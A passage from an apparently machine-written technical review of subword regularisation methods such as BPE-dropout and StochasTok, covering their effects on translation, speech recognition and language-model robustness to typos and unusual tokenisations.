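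The effect of dropout on both sides does reverse as the training data grows. This is probably because dropout on the target side makes the model predict how the tokeniser randomly split the words, as well as the words themselves. With little data the extra variety still helps, but with 16 million examples it adds little, and the model must still spread its probability over many segmentations of the same translation.

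He, Haffari and Norouzi (2020), in *Dynamic Programming Encoding for Subword Segmentation in Neural Machine Translation*, used BPE-dropout on the source side but gave each target sentence one fixed segmentation. A helper model, trained on the summed probability of all possible segmentations, chose the target segmentation. Over ten translation directions, this scored on average 0.55 BLEU higher than BPE-dropout on both sides. Part of that gain may come from better segmentations rather than from removing randomness on the target side.

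The benefit on misspelt text shrinks less than the benefit on clean text as the training set grows, which theory also predicts. It is 1.83 BLEU with 4 million English-French sentence pairs and 1.71 with 16 million. These figures are not perfectly comparable, because the first model used dropout on both the source and the target, and the second only on the source. Provilkov and colleagues did not run this test on the smaller subsets.

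Park, Sung and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Subword Regularization for Robust Neural Machine Translation*, trained French-to-English models on 232,000 sentence pairs and applied the same three kinds of typo to 10% of the source words. Kudo's sampling raised BLEU by 2.5 on this text, but by only 0.2 on clean text. The benefit on misspelt text thus seems to be about two points at both ends of the range, although the sampling methods and test sets differ.

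Longer training may explain part of some gains. Provilkov and colleagues trained each model until it stopped improving, and the models with dropout often took longer. At 4 million English-French pairs, the BPE model trained on 100,000 batches and the model with dropout on both sides trained on 600,000. At 16 million pairs, the BPE model and the model with dropout on the source side only both trained on 345,000 batches, so the last row of the misspelling table is the fairest of the four comparisons. It still shows a gain of 1.71. The German rows are also reasonably fair, since the dropout models trained on 7% more batches in one direction and 17% more in the other.

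### Retests of the clean gain

The benefit on clean text has been smaller in later experiments. Testing Kudo's method on the same French-to-English data, Kudo found a gain of 1.8 BLEU, Provilkov and colleagues 0.7, and Park and colleagues 0.2. Provilkov and colleagues suggest that Kudo's vocabulary of 16,000 pieces was too large for small training sets and weakened the BPE baseline. But Park and colleagues also used 16,000 pieces and found the smallest gain. The type of network may matter more, since Kudo used an older recurrent design and the other two groups used transformers.

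The gain from BPE-dropout also shrank. He et al. measured an average gain of 0.35 BLEU over ten translation directions, with three training runs each. From German to English they measured a gain of 0.03, compared with the 1.5 that Provilkov et al. had found on nearly the same training data. He et al. were promoting a competing method, but they did tune the dropout probability, settling on 0.05. These retests used only clean text, so they don't bear on the misspelling result.

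### Does the model learn how words are built?

Provilkov and colleagues attribute the robustness to their models learning how words are composed of smaller parts. Ordinary BPE keeps common words whole, so a model has few chances to learn this. A frequent string of letters may occur thousands of times inside larger tokens but hardly ever as its own token. BPE-dropout breaks up the larger tokens, so the smaller ones occur more often and in more words.

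The learned embeddings differ accordingly. In the BPE model, the nearest neighbours of the fragment "comptroll" include "icial", "supervis" and "yugosl", which have nothing obvious in common with it. In the BPE-dropout model, they include "comptroller", "comptrollership" and "controlled". To check this over the whole vocabulary, Provilkov and colleagues took each token's ten nearest neighbours and calculated what share of their four-letter sequences also occur in the token. The share was 0.18 for BPE and 0.29 for BPE-dropout. In a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, rare tokens were mostly separate from common ones in the BPE model but mixed with them in the BPE-dropout model.

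This suggests, but doesn't show, that the embeddings cause the robustness. The four-letter measure only detects shared spelling, which doesn't always help translation. For example, "troll" is among the neighbours of "comptroll", but their meanings are unrelated. The rare tokens may also have better embeddings only because the model saw them more often, not because it learned how words are built in general.

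Speech recognition is a separate check, because a system that can build words from small parts should be better at transcribing words absent from its training data. In *Dynamic Acoustic Unit Augmentation With BPE-Dropout for Low-Resource End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Laptev, Andrusenko and colleagues (2021) trained recognisers on 73 hours of Turkish telephone calls and 51 hours of Georgian ones. They applied BPE-dropout to the transcripts, which randomises the target output rather than the audio input.

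With a vocabulary of 3,000 pieces, the Turkish word error rate, roughly the number of mistakes per hundred words spoken, fell from 49.2% to 43.2%. The share of previously unseen words that the system recognised correctly rose from 9.9% to 19.7%. Part of the drop in the error rate offset a poor choice of vocabulary size. With the best size for each method, the error rate fell by 2.9 points in Turkish and 3.2 in Georgian.

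The pattern across vocabulary sizes supports the explanation. In Turkish, BPE-dropout lowered the error rate by 1.7 points with 500 pieces and by 6.0 with 3,000. A large vocabulary keeps more words whole, so ordinary training includes fewer examples of short tokens and BPE-dropout can help more. With 3,000 pieces, BPE-dropout raised the proportion of single-character tokens in training from 7% to 22%. Laptev and colleagues also tried a system that produced only single characters. It got 16.5% of the unseen words right but had an overall error rate of 53.0%. BPE-dropout spelled unseen words as well as this system did while keeping the advantages of longer tokens.

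### Training on misspellings directly

A more obvious remedy for typos is to include them in the training data. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, collected real human errors from sources such as Wikipedia edits and learners' essays. They replaced every source word that had a recorded error, up to half of all words, and a German-to-English system that used BPE fell from 34.2 to 10.7 BLEU. Running a spell-checker on the input first raised Google Translate's score on misspelt German from 18.6 to 25.0, still far below its 38.7 on clean text, and slightly lowered its score on misspelt Czech.

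They then trained a simple French-to-English model, which represents each word by the average of its letters' embeddings, on text in which one letter of each word was replaced with a neighbouring key. Its score on keyboard typos rose from 4.3 to 29.8, but its score on real human errors rose only from 12.6 to 13.2. Training on human errors raised the latter score to 27.5. These results clearly fit the theory's third prediction, that training with one kind of noise protects a model against that kind and hardly at all against others.

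But later work showed that training on artificial noise can make a model more robust to real errors if the mixture is right. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) left 60% of the source words unchanged and split the rest equally among random deletions, insertions, substitutions and swaps of neighbouring letters. They drew new noise each time a sentence came up. Their model processed source words letter by letter with a small convolutional network, so it did not use BPE on the source side.

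On German text with as many human errors inserted as possible, affecting 39% of tokens, this raised the BLEU score from 12.5 to 23.3, but lowered it by 0.7 on clean text. French improved by 8.0 and Czech by 2.3.

Deletions mattered most. Without them, the German score fell from 23.3 to 15.0, while removing swaps made almost no difference. Training on substitutions alone was slightly worse than training without noise, which may explain why keyboard typos helped so little in Belinkov and Bisk's experiments. Karpukhin and colleagues suspect that deletions and insertions help because they change the distances between letters, which their network otherwise learns to rely on.

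Training on typos seems to protect at least as well as random segmentation. When human errors affected about 10% of the German tokens, the usual model lost 6.3 BLEU and the noise-trained model lost 2.2, about two-thirds less. In French and Czech, with errors in 13% and 6% of tokens, noise training reduced the loss by about a third. BPE-dropout reduced it by a similar amount, 28% to 44%, although those models faced random typos rather than human ones and had far more training data. Someone who expects typos could use both methods, since training on typos changes the letters and random segmentation changes only where words are split.

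The methods may differ more on informal writing. Karpukhin and colleagues found no clear change on a set of Reddit comments, where scores fell by 0.5 BLEU in one translation direction and rose by 0.5 in the other. They point out that such text contains few typos and is hard mainly because of slang, new names, emoticons and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique". *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) reports that noise designed to imitate social media recovers some of the lost accuracy. Random segmentation also seems to help. Park and colleagues found that Kudo's sampling raised scores by 0.8 to 1.9 BLEU on comments from the same Reddit collection. New names and slang tend to be split into small pieces, so training on such pieces should help the model translate them.

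### Choosing better segmentations

Park and colleagues also asked whether random choice is the best way to pick training segmentations. Their method looks for segmentations that the current model handles badly. For each selected word, it computes the gradient of the translation loss, which gives the direction of embedding change that would raise the loss fastest. It then picks the segmentation that lies furthest in that direction from the canonical one. To compare segmentations with different numbers of pieces, it first averages the embeddings of the pieces in each. The method may miss the worst segmentations because the gradient is a poor guide to the loss over distances as long as those between segmentations.

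The adversarial method still worked better than random sampling. On French text with typos in half the words, ordinary training scored 11.4 BLEU, Kudo's random sampling 14.7 and the adversarial method 21.8. On clean French the three were within 0.6 BLEU of each other. Park and colleagues did not compare their method with BPE-dropout. They tested on random typos, so the gains are in average-case robustness, even though the training segmentations were chosen to be harmful.

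*Distributional Properties of Subword Regularization* (Cognetta, Zouhar and Okazaki, 2024) criticised BPE-dropout for producing too little variety. It found that BPE-dropout with p = 0.1 split "tokenization" in the canonical way (to, ken, ization) 97.77% of the time.

That figure is higher than the published algorithm should allow, because the last merge in a word is subject to its own random draw and is kept at most 90% of the time. The software probably handled skipped merges slightly differently. The complaint is still fair, since under the toy vocabulary the published algorithm keeps "lower" in its canonical form 87% of the time, and the other eight segmentations have probabilities ranging from 0.08% to 8%.

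Cognetta and colleagues replaced BPE-dropout with uniform sampling, which keeps a word's canonical segmentation with probability 1 − p and otherwise picks one of all its segmentations with equal probability. On 160,000 English-to-German sentence pairs, BPE scored 28.4, BPE-dropout 29.4 and uniform sampling up to 30.2. On 600,000 English-to-Romanian pairs, uniform sampling was at most 0.15 ahead of BPE-dropout, and on 2 million English-French pairs its advantage was inconsistent. The experiments included no significance tests. They used only clean text, so it remains open whether the extra variety also helps with typos.

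Their result seems to conflict with that of Kudo, who found that uniform sampling hurt translation, especially with no limit on the number of segmentations, because the two schemes differ in how often they include canonical text in training. Kudo's version drew uniformly from all segmentations of the whole sentence, nearly all of which split many of its words. Cognetta and colleagues left at least three-quarters of the words in canonical form. A scheme can include any number of rare segmentations if it gives enough weight to the one used at test time.

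### Where the method stands

The evidence favours light dropout on the source side, and dropout on the target side only when the training set is small. Dropout may lengthen training, but translation takes only about 3% more time than with a BPE model of the same vocabulary size. Laptev and colleagues note that by 2021 several translation systems for languages with little data had adopted it. The case for dropout is strongest for such languages and for messy input, and weak for large systems that translate well-edited text.

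More recent work applies the method to general language models. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) studies BPE-dropout in pretraining models for languages with little text. A vocabulary shared between many languages tends to split words from smaller languages into many pieces, so a model for such a language has to work with fragments even when every word is spelt correctly.

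## Language models trained on a single segmentation

Most general-purpose language models train almost entirely on canonical segmentations, yet many perform fairly well on unfamiliar ones. Classical theory gives no reason to expect this, because their training does not penalise a model for treating two segmentations of the same text differently. These models' scores on unfamiliar segmentations are the baseline that any randomised training has to beat.

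### English benchmarks

Zheng and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 20 benchmarks, eleven multiple-choice and nine with short written answers. All three had been instruction-tuned, meaning fine-tuned on instructions paired with good responses. The models received each question segmented in three ways: canonically, letter by letter, and at random, with the random segmentation drawn uniformly from those that split the canonical tokens further. The table shows how much of its canonical score each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

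| Model | Random segmentation | Letter by letter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models rank in the same order on canonical text. This suggests that stronger models are more robust, though three models are weak evidence for a trend. Performance also fell steadily as the segmentation became finer.

These percentages make the weaker models look more robust than they are, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. OLMo-2-7B scored 85.4% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 36.4% when given the questions letter by letter. It kept 43% of its score, but only 19% of its margin over the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

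Llama-3.1-8B did better on some tasks with segmentations it had rarely seen in training than with the canonical one. It counted letters correctly 73.5% of the time when words were split into single letters, compared with 66.5% with canonical tokens. Its tokeniser groups the digits of long numbers in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000, 0. Grouping them from the right, as people do, raised its score on ten-digit addition and subtraction from 36.5% to 70.2%.

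### What instruction tuning adds

Base models, which have been pretrained but not instruction-tuned, respond very differently. Given a letter-by-letter prompt, the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 wrote repetitive, misspelt text with words such as "Yoou" and "haviin". At best, 32% of their words were among the 10,000 most common English words. Most of the improvement came with the first stage of instruction tuning, which trains on example responses.

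The base models seem to have extracted more meaning from the prompts than their output suggests. When Zheng and colleagues prompted the Llama 3.1 base model to repeat a word given in fragments, it was right 90.8% of the time, almost as often as the instruction-tuned version (92.0%). But neither version did much better than guessing (50%) at distinguishing a correctly spelt word in fragments from a real misspelling. The base model scored 48.2% and the instruction-tuned version 55.8%.

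Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest that both kinds of model process fragmented text as if it were misspelt. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it produces more misspelt text. An instruction-tuned model has learned to write a fluent response whatever the instruction looks like.

To test this, they fine-tuned a base Llama model with one billion parameters. After normal instruction tuning, 79% of the words in its responses to letter-by-letter prompts were common English words. The model remained robust when plain "Question" and "Answer" labels replaced the usual markers between instruction and response. The share of common words fell to 7% without any markers, and to 18% when the markers were kept but placed in the middle of ordinary passages. To handle these prompts, the model apparently has to learn that its response is a separate turn in a conversation.

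Instruction tuning thus explains why the output is fluent, but the ability to read fragments seems to develop earlier. Throughout the pretraining of OLMo-2-7B, Jain and colleagues gave the model a passage in a random segmentation, followed by the same passage in canonical form, and measured how well it predicted the second copy. In the finished model, the average log loss on the second copy was about 0.06 per token, compared with about 2.5 without the first copy. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 94% and 8% for the correct token. The first copy helped more as pretraining progressed.

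They also compared the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. During pretraining, the states for random segmentations moved closer to the canonical ones in every layer they plotted except the last, where the distance grew. The last layer's output is only a rescaled version of the previous layer's, so these distances partly reflect the size of the numbers and are weaker evidence than the prediction test.

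On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the model's failure rate fell in two steps, first early in pretraining and then at the start of instruction tuning. It did so with both canonical and random segmentations, but stayed higher with random ones throughout. Jain and colleagues conclude that robustness grows with general ability and is not a separate skill.

### How early layers rebuild words

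A model that normally receives "France" as one token can often still answer questions about France when the word is split into six separate letters. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, propose that the model first rebuilds the word internally and then processes it as usual.

Three instruction-tuned models received questions letter by letter, and their hidden states in each layer were compared with the embeddings of every token in the vocabulary. A canonical token counted as recovered if it was among the five best matches for at least one letter. In the best layer, Gemma-2-9B recovered about 96% of the canonical tokens, Llama-3.2-3B between 56% and 71%, and Qwen2.5-7B between 51% and 55%, depending on the benchmark.

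The model might not use a recovered word, so Yang and colleagues tested this by subtracting the component that matches the canonical token from the hidden states. Accuracy fell substantially when they did this from an early layer onwards, and hardly at all when they started at a late layer. But starting early alters more layers, and they report no comparison with removing unrelated components, so some of the drop may come from altering the hidden states at all rather than from removing the word.

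Their second intervention is more convincing. They blocked attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, among letters of the same word. Doing this in the first five layers reduced word recovery in all three models. In one example, they blocked it only within the word "France" in a letter-by-letter question about the country's capital. The probability of "Paris" fell from 99.98% to 18%, while "Rome" rose to 17% and "Berlin" to 12%. The model still answered with capital cities but no longer reliably identified the country.

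Word recovery does not fully explain which models are robust. On ARC-Easy, letter-by-letter input lowered accuracy by 2.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 35.8 points for Llama-3.2-3B, although the Llama model recovered more words. This may be partly because the Llama model recovered only about a quarter of the words in its early layers and most of the rest in much later layers, where removing them hardly affected its answers. However, Mistral-7B's recovery pattern was similar to Qwen2.5-7B's, but its accuracy fell from 83.5% to 25.1%, which is no better than guessing.

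In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced in more detail how the model rebuilds split words. They took English words that are single tokens in Llama 2, split each into two pieces, and compared the hidden state near the end of the network with the one for the unsplit word. For example, the model rebuilds "poor" well from "po" and "or", but "error" badly from "err" and "or".

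They then ran such pairs and copied the output of a single component from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the attention output of the second of the 32 layers moved the final hidden state 53% of the way towards the other word. When the two words shared their first piece instead of their last, copying the attention output had almost no effect, but copying the output of the same layer's feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, moved the hidden state 53% of the way. Attention therefore carries information from the first piece to the second, and the feed-forward network combines the two. Busigin and Pinter found the same split between attention and feed-forward networks in all twelve models they tested, although models with a learned embedding for each position needed more layers for it.

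Whether the rebuilding works depends on where the word is split. The model's top next-token prediction was the same as for the unsplit word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the best match to the unsplit word, but only 24% of the time in the worst fifth. Splitting "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced" left the predictions almost unchanged. Splitting it into "advance" and "d", which looks more natural to a reader, made the model predict continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began a new word like "draft" or "diet".

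The experiment covers only words that have their own token. The tokenizer always splits rare words and names into several tokens, so they have no single-token version to compare with.

### Twenty-seven languages

Tokeniser vocabularies contain more tokens for English than for most other languages, so English results may not hold in other languages. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* tested three instruction-tuned models in 27 languages, including English. The table gives the percentage of its canonical score that each model lost, averaged across languages, first for random segmentation and then for letter-by-letter input.

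| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 27.5 / 48.7 | 19.9 / 21.9 | 7.9 / 17.6 |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 24.4 / 41.4 | 12.0 / 13.6 | 14.7 / 15.7 |
| Exam questions | 20.4 / 35.0 | 9.0 / 13.7 | 9.8 / 18.7 |
| School science questions | 24.3 / 41.2 | 8.5 / 16.0 | 9.9 / 26.7 |
| Choosing how a passage continues | 25.8 / 43.8 | 12.2 / 21.1 | 10.0 / 27.3 |
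| Reading comprehension | 20.2 / 35.6 | 6.7 / 10.4 | 7.4 / 19.6 |
| Average | 23.8 / 41.0 | 11.4 / 16.1 | 9.9 / 20.9 |

Llama-3.1-8B was also tested in the English experiments, where it lost 12.3% with random segmentations and 20.6% with letter-by-letter segmentation. Its losses across 27 languages are about twice as large, but the comparison is rough because the benchmarks and the sampling method differ.

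The pattern across tasks differs too. In English, models kept more of their performance when they wrote out an answer than when they picked one from a list. Zheng and colleagues suggested that writing helps because the model then reads its own words, which are canonically segmented. But with random segmentations, all three models lost more, on average, on the two tasks with written answers (the first two rows of the table) than on the other four. Either the explanation is wrong or something else outweighs this effect in other languages.

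The most affected languages vary by model. On the science questions, finer segmentation hurt Qwen3-8B most in languages such as Basque, Dutch and Hungarian, and Gemma-3-12B most in Dutch, Swedish, Croatian and Basque. Llama-3.1-8B also did much worse in German, French and Portuguese. English was relatively stable in all three models. The 27-language study attributes these differences partly to how much text the models were trained on in each language, but text in German, French and Dutch is plentiful.

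Unusual segmentations are generally longer, and the extra length could itself lower accuracy. To check this, the study repeated the science test, apparently with Qwen3-8B, using only segmentations within 5% of the canonical length. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 87.9% in English, from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic and from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian, and rose slightly in French. The average loss was about 2.8 points, compared with 6.5 for unrestricted random segmentation. Keeping the length about the same therefore removes more than half of the loss, though such segmentations probably also change fewer words.

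The study also reports that languages with more canonical tokens per word are more sensitive to other segmentations. Its statistical tests support a narrower claim, because they compare science questions within each of four languages. Among English questions with the same canonical result, one more token per word cut the odds of a correct answer on a random segmentation by about two-thirds. The reduction was almost as large in Chinese but only about 13% in Basque and Italian.

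A model can look robust to random segmentation if its tokeniser already splits text almost into single characters, because there is little left to split. Qwen3-8B's tokeniser does this in nine languages, including Gujarati, Tamil and Kannada, so the main results exclude them. A typical Gujarati sentence has around a dozen possible segmentations under that tokeniser, compared with about 10⁶⁰ under Gemma's. Random segmentation lowered Qwen3-8B's science score in Gujarati by only 1.7 points, whereas Gemma-3-12B's score in Kannada fell by 12 points, from 56.7% to 44.6%.

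A strong model may lose only a few per cent in English, but these results show that this is a poor guide to its losses in Hungarian or Kannada.

### Is randomised training still necessary?

Large models trained on varied text may already have the robustness that randomised training is meant to provide. Ordinary text contains variants of the same word, like those of "strawberry" in the first section, which encourage a model to learn how its tokens are spelt. Such text may therefore act as a mild form of random segmentation.

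Larger models clearly handle unusual segmentation better within some families. Yang and colleagues found that letter-by-letter input lowered the Qwen2.5 models' ARC-Easy scores by 24.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 at 3 billion and 2.3 at 7 billion. Size helped less in tests across many languages, where going from 4 to 14 billion parameters reduced Qwen3's performance drop from random segmentation by only about a quarter, from 14.6% to 10.8% on finding answers in passages and from 21.1% to 16.2% on maths.

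But the results for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B show that size cannot be the whole explanation. Jain and colleagues likewise found the smallest gap between canonical and random segmentations in Qwen3-8B and a much larger one in Gemma, although the Gemma model they list has 27 billion parameters. Training data and methods presumably matter too, but none of these experiments isolates their effects.

Even the best models can also do badly on individual tests despite a high average. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 90.8% of its average performance when text was split into single letters. But on Winograd, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, its score fell from 72.4% to 45.8%, about what guessing between two answers would give.

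All these accuracy tests draw segmentations at random, so they measure average-case robustness. Some evidence suggests that rare segmentations can matter a great deal. On five programming problems, Jain and colleagues found that only 20 of 1,280 random segmentations led to a working program. Starting from those 20, they merged neighbouring tokens one pair at a time, keeping each merge if the new program still worked, and found 459 more successful segmentations. An attacker could search for harmful segmentations in much the same way. Average-case robustness can also shrink after fine-tuning on a narrow task.

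For a strong model that handles ordinary English, randomised training could therefore recover only a few per cent of average performance. The gain could be larger for smaller models, for many other languages and for any system that faces deliberate attacks, if the method works in those cases.

It is still unknown how much accuracy the most capable current models lose when their input is segmented differently. The accuracy tests described here cover only open models with at most 27 billion parameters, and the newest of them, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, came out in 2025. Outsiders usually can't run this test on closed commercial models, because the services accept text and apply their own tokeniser. If the trend within the Qwen family continues, the largest models should lose very little accuracy in English, but model families differ, so the loss is hard to predict for any particular model.

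## Random segmentation during language model pretraining

Ordinary pretraining gives a language model some ability to handle unusual segmentations. Pretraining on random segmentations exposes it to far more of them, but uses part of its training on segmentations it will rarely encounter in use. So far researchers have tried this only on small models, the largest with 275 million parameters.

### Splitting tokens at random

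*STOCHASTOK* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that randomly splits tokens in the canonical segmentation, which the ordinary tokeniser produces. StochasTok repeatedly picks a random position in the token sequence and replaces the token there with two shorter vocabulary tokens that spell the same string. If several pairs are possible, it chooses one at random, and if there are none, it leaves the token unchanged. The number of these steps is the number of canonical tokens multiplied by α, the expansion proportion.

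Suppose the vocabulary contains hug, hu, ug and the single letters. The first step splits hug into either h + ug or hu + g, with equal probability. The second step picks one of the two tokens. Half the time it picks the single letter, which it cannot split, and otherwise it produces h + u + g. After two steps, the word has a 50% chance of being h + u + g, a 25% chance of being h + ug and a 25% chance of being hu + g.

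In a longer text, the steps are spread across different words. With α = 0.1, a passage of 500 tokens gets 50 steps, which affect about one in eleven of the original tokens. With α = 0.5, the steps affect about a third of them.

BPE-dropout randomises the merges, so it needs the merge table and has to tokenise the text again for each new version. StochasTok needs only the vocabulary, works with any tokeniser and can start from stored canonical tokens. The strength of StochasTok is also easier to control. When Steger and colleagues applied BPE-dropout 50,000 times to a 15-word sentence, it added an average of 0.75 splits with p = 0.1 and 22 with p = 0.5, where the number ranged from 6 to 44.

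Sims and colleagues also object that BPE-dropout can produce pieces missing from a model's vocabulary. This applies only to tokenisers that delete intermediate pieces, and standard BPE keeps them. StochasTok itself favours some segmentations and cannot produce others.

### Spelling and arithmetic

Sims and colleagues pretrained models with 50 million parameters on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, using canonical segmentation, StochasTok with α = 0.1, or BPE-dropout with p = 0.1. They then fine-tuned each model on canonical text to answer questions about spelling, such as which of four words contains the most n's. The StochasTok model soon answered almost every question correctly. The canonically pretrained model never reached high accuracy, and the BPE-dropout model's accuracy was between the two.

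BPE-dropout may have done worse partly because it adds fewer splits than StochasTok at the same setting of 0.1. In the 15-word sentence, it adds less than one on average, whereas StochasTok would add one or two.

These questions were segmented canonically in both fine-tuning and testing, so the result concerns knowledge of spelling, not robustness. The StochasTok model had apparently learned in pretraining which letters its tokens contain. It also did well on questions about substrings whose lengths did not appear in the fine-tuning data. Any α between 0.01 and 0.2 worked well. A 275-million-parameter model with a different architecture and training text showed a similar benefit.

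Sims and colleagues came closer to testing robustness with an arithmetic experiment. They trained four models to add numbers up to 1,000, one each on questions segmented canonically, digit by digit, by BPE-dropout and by StochasTok, then tested every model on all four kinds of segmentation. The digit-by-digit model was nearly perfect on digit-by-digit questions but almost always wrong on the others, while the StochasTok model was nearly perfect on all four kinds. Sims and colleagues describe the other three kinds as unseen in the StochasTok model's training, but StochasTok leaves many numbers whole and can split others into digits, so it can probably produce most of these test segmentations.

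StochasTok can also help a model that has already been pretrained without it. Sims and colleagues took the 50-million-parameter model they had pretrained canonically for 30,000 steps and continued its pretraining with StochasTok for a few thousand more. After fine-tuning, it answered the spelling questions almost perfectly, which the same number of extra steps on canonical text did not achieve. They repeated the experiment with 7,000 extra steps on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. StochasTok again raised accuracy considerably, and extra canonical training had no effect.

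StochasTok also made the models' output more consistent across different segmentations of the same text. Sims and colleagues gave two models six segmentations of "The chef sighed and put the". The model trained with StochasTok continued with "dish on the table" for five of the six, while the canonical model's continuations varied and included one about a knife in the chef's mouth and fragments such as "au". Inside the StochasTok model, the hidden states for different segmentations of a word moved closer together from layer to layer, which did not happen in the canonical model.

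### Perplexity

Sims and colleagues report no drop in performance on standard language benchmarks with α = 0.1. Steger and colleagues pretrained the same kind of model on OpenWebText with α = 0.5, and the downside is easier to see in their results.

They measured it with perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token, where lower is better. For example, a model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/30 has a perplexity of 30. The table shows perplexity on held-out text that was tokenised canonically or split by StochasTok.

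| Pretraining | Canonical text | Split with α = 0.1 | Split with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 29.77 | 98.08 | 474.72 |
| StochasTok, α = 0.5 | 53.06 | 43.89 | 30.28 |

Each column compares two models on text segmented the same way, so the comparisons are fair. StochasTok made the model much better at predicting split text but clearly worse at predicting canonical text.

Comparing perplexities across a row is misleading because perplexity averages over tokens, and the split text has more of them. A passage of 100 canonical tokens becomes about 150 tokens when α is 0.5. The StochasTok model's perplexity of 30.28 on heavily split text is close to the canonical model's 29.77 on canonical text, but its total log loss on that passage is about 512 (150 tokens at 3.41 each), compared with 339 (100 tokens at 3.39 each) for the canonical model. The average stays low because the later pieces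 of a word are easy to guess from the first.

On canonical text, the StochasTok model's log loss is 3.97 per token, 17% higher than the canonical model's. This overstates how much worse it predicts text, because it also learned to predict non-canonical tokens. With α = 0.5, about a third of the tokens in its training text were split into smaller ones. Even a perfect model of such text would give a whole token only about two-thirds of the probability it should have in canonical text, which would raise perplexity by half, from the canonical model's 29.77 to about 45. On this rough estimate, only the remaining rise, from 45 to 53, reflects poorer prediction of the text itself.

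Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, proposed a measure that avoids this problem by adding up the probabilities of all segmentations of a text. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, found that for ordinary models the sum usually changes the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5%. It should matter much more for a model trained to use many segmentations, but Steger and colleagues report perplexity only for single segmentations. The exact sum is intractable for a whole text, though narrower versions can require little extra computation. *zip2zip++* (2026) adds up the ways of spelling each of its compressed tokens, which takes 1.6 times as much computation as ordinary perplexity.

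### Benchmarks and typos

Steger and colleagues also tested the two models on multiple-choice benchmarks, without fine-tuning. BLiMP tests grammar, COPA tests cause and effect, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the right continuation of a passage.

| Benchmark | Canonical text: canonical pretraining | Canonical text: StochasTok | Split text: canonical pretraining | Split text: StochasTok |
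|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 37.8% | 33.0% | 27.2% | 31.2% |
| BLiMP | 84.8% | 83.0% | 69.0% | 80.4% |
| COPA | 66.0% | 61.0% | 49.0% | 59.0% |
| HellaSwag | 31.6% | 29.6% | 27.4% | 30.6% |

StochasTok lowered scores by 1.8 to 5 points on canonical text and raised them by 3.2 to 11.4 points on text split with α = 0.5. The 4.8-point loss on ARC-Easy is more than a third of the canonical model's margin over guessing. Part of this loss may again come from the scoring, which compares the probabilities of canonically segmented answers. A model that spreads its probability over other segmentations can rank these answers less accurately.

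Typos and other natural variations are a harder test because they also change the letters. Overall accuracy on the canonically segmented TokSuite questions of Altıntaş and colleagues fell slightly, from 37.5% to 36.2%. Accuracy rose from 29.3% to 41.5% on keyboard typos and from 35% to 50% on historical spellings, but fell from 37.8% to 27.0% on abbreviations and from 58.5% to 41.5% on contractions.

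This pattern is plausible because practice with small pieces should help with typos, as it seemed to in translation, but an abbreviation leaves out most of a word's letters, so knowing how the full word splits helps little. However, the percentages imply only about 40 questions per category, which makes the gain on keyboard typos five questions and the loss on abbreviations four. Steger and colleagues also singled out these categories because they changed the most. The results are therefore weak evidence that the benefit carries over to typos.

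When Steger and colleagues also split the TokSuite questions at random, the StochasTok model had the higher overall accuracy, at 35.4% against 29.7%.

Much of the robustness disappears if later training uses only canonically segmented text. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned the small models on canonically segmented text from CUTE, a set of spelling and letter-editing tasks. The models pretrained with α = 0, 0.1 and 0.5 then scored 62%, 73% and 79% on clean inputs. Their accuracy fell to 7%, 27% and 21% when a search starting from the canonical segmentation chose the most harmful segmentation it could find, and to 2%, 9% and 9% when the search started from a random segmentation.

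### Small training sets

Randomisation should be most useful when a model goes through the same text many times. Visser, Grobler and Dunaiski tested this in *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization*, using BERT models, which learn by filling in hidden tokens. They pretrained models on either 100 MB of text, with about 1,500 passes through it, or 1 GB (roughly 220 million tokens), with about 300 passes.

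Visser and colleagues worked in English, Spanish, French, German, Kiswahili and isiXhosa, and used BPE-dropout with a probability of 5% in pretraining and 10% in fine-tuning. The table averages the scores for the four European languages, with ten fine-tuning runs per language. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For this task, the models trained on a tenth of the usual examples. In PAWS-X, the model decides whether two similar sentences mean the same thing. The third task is finding names in a text, scored with F1, a measure that balances missed names against false ones.

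| Task and pretraining text | No dropout | Fine-tuning only | Pretraining only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, 100 MB | 57.4 | 58.2 | 58.7 | 60.3 |
| XNLI, 1 GB | 69.5 | 70.4 | 69.9 | 70.8 |
| PAWS-X, 100 MB | 79.2 | 79.1 | 80.1 | 81.3 |
| PAWS-X, 1 GB | 88.0 | 88.3 | 88.1 | 88.6 |
| Names, 100 MB | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.9 | 82.9 |
| Names, 1 GB | 85.4 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 85.6 |

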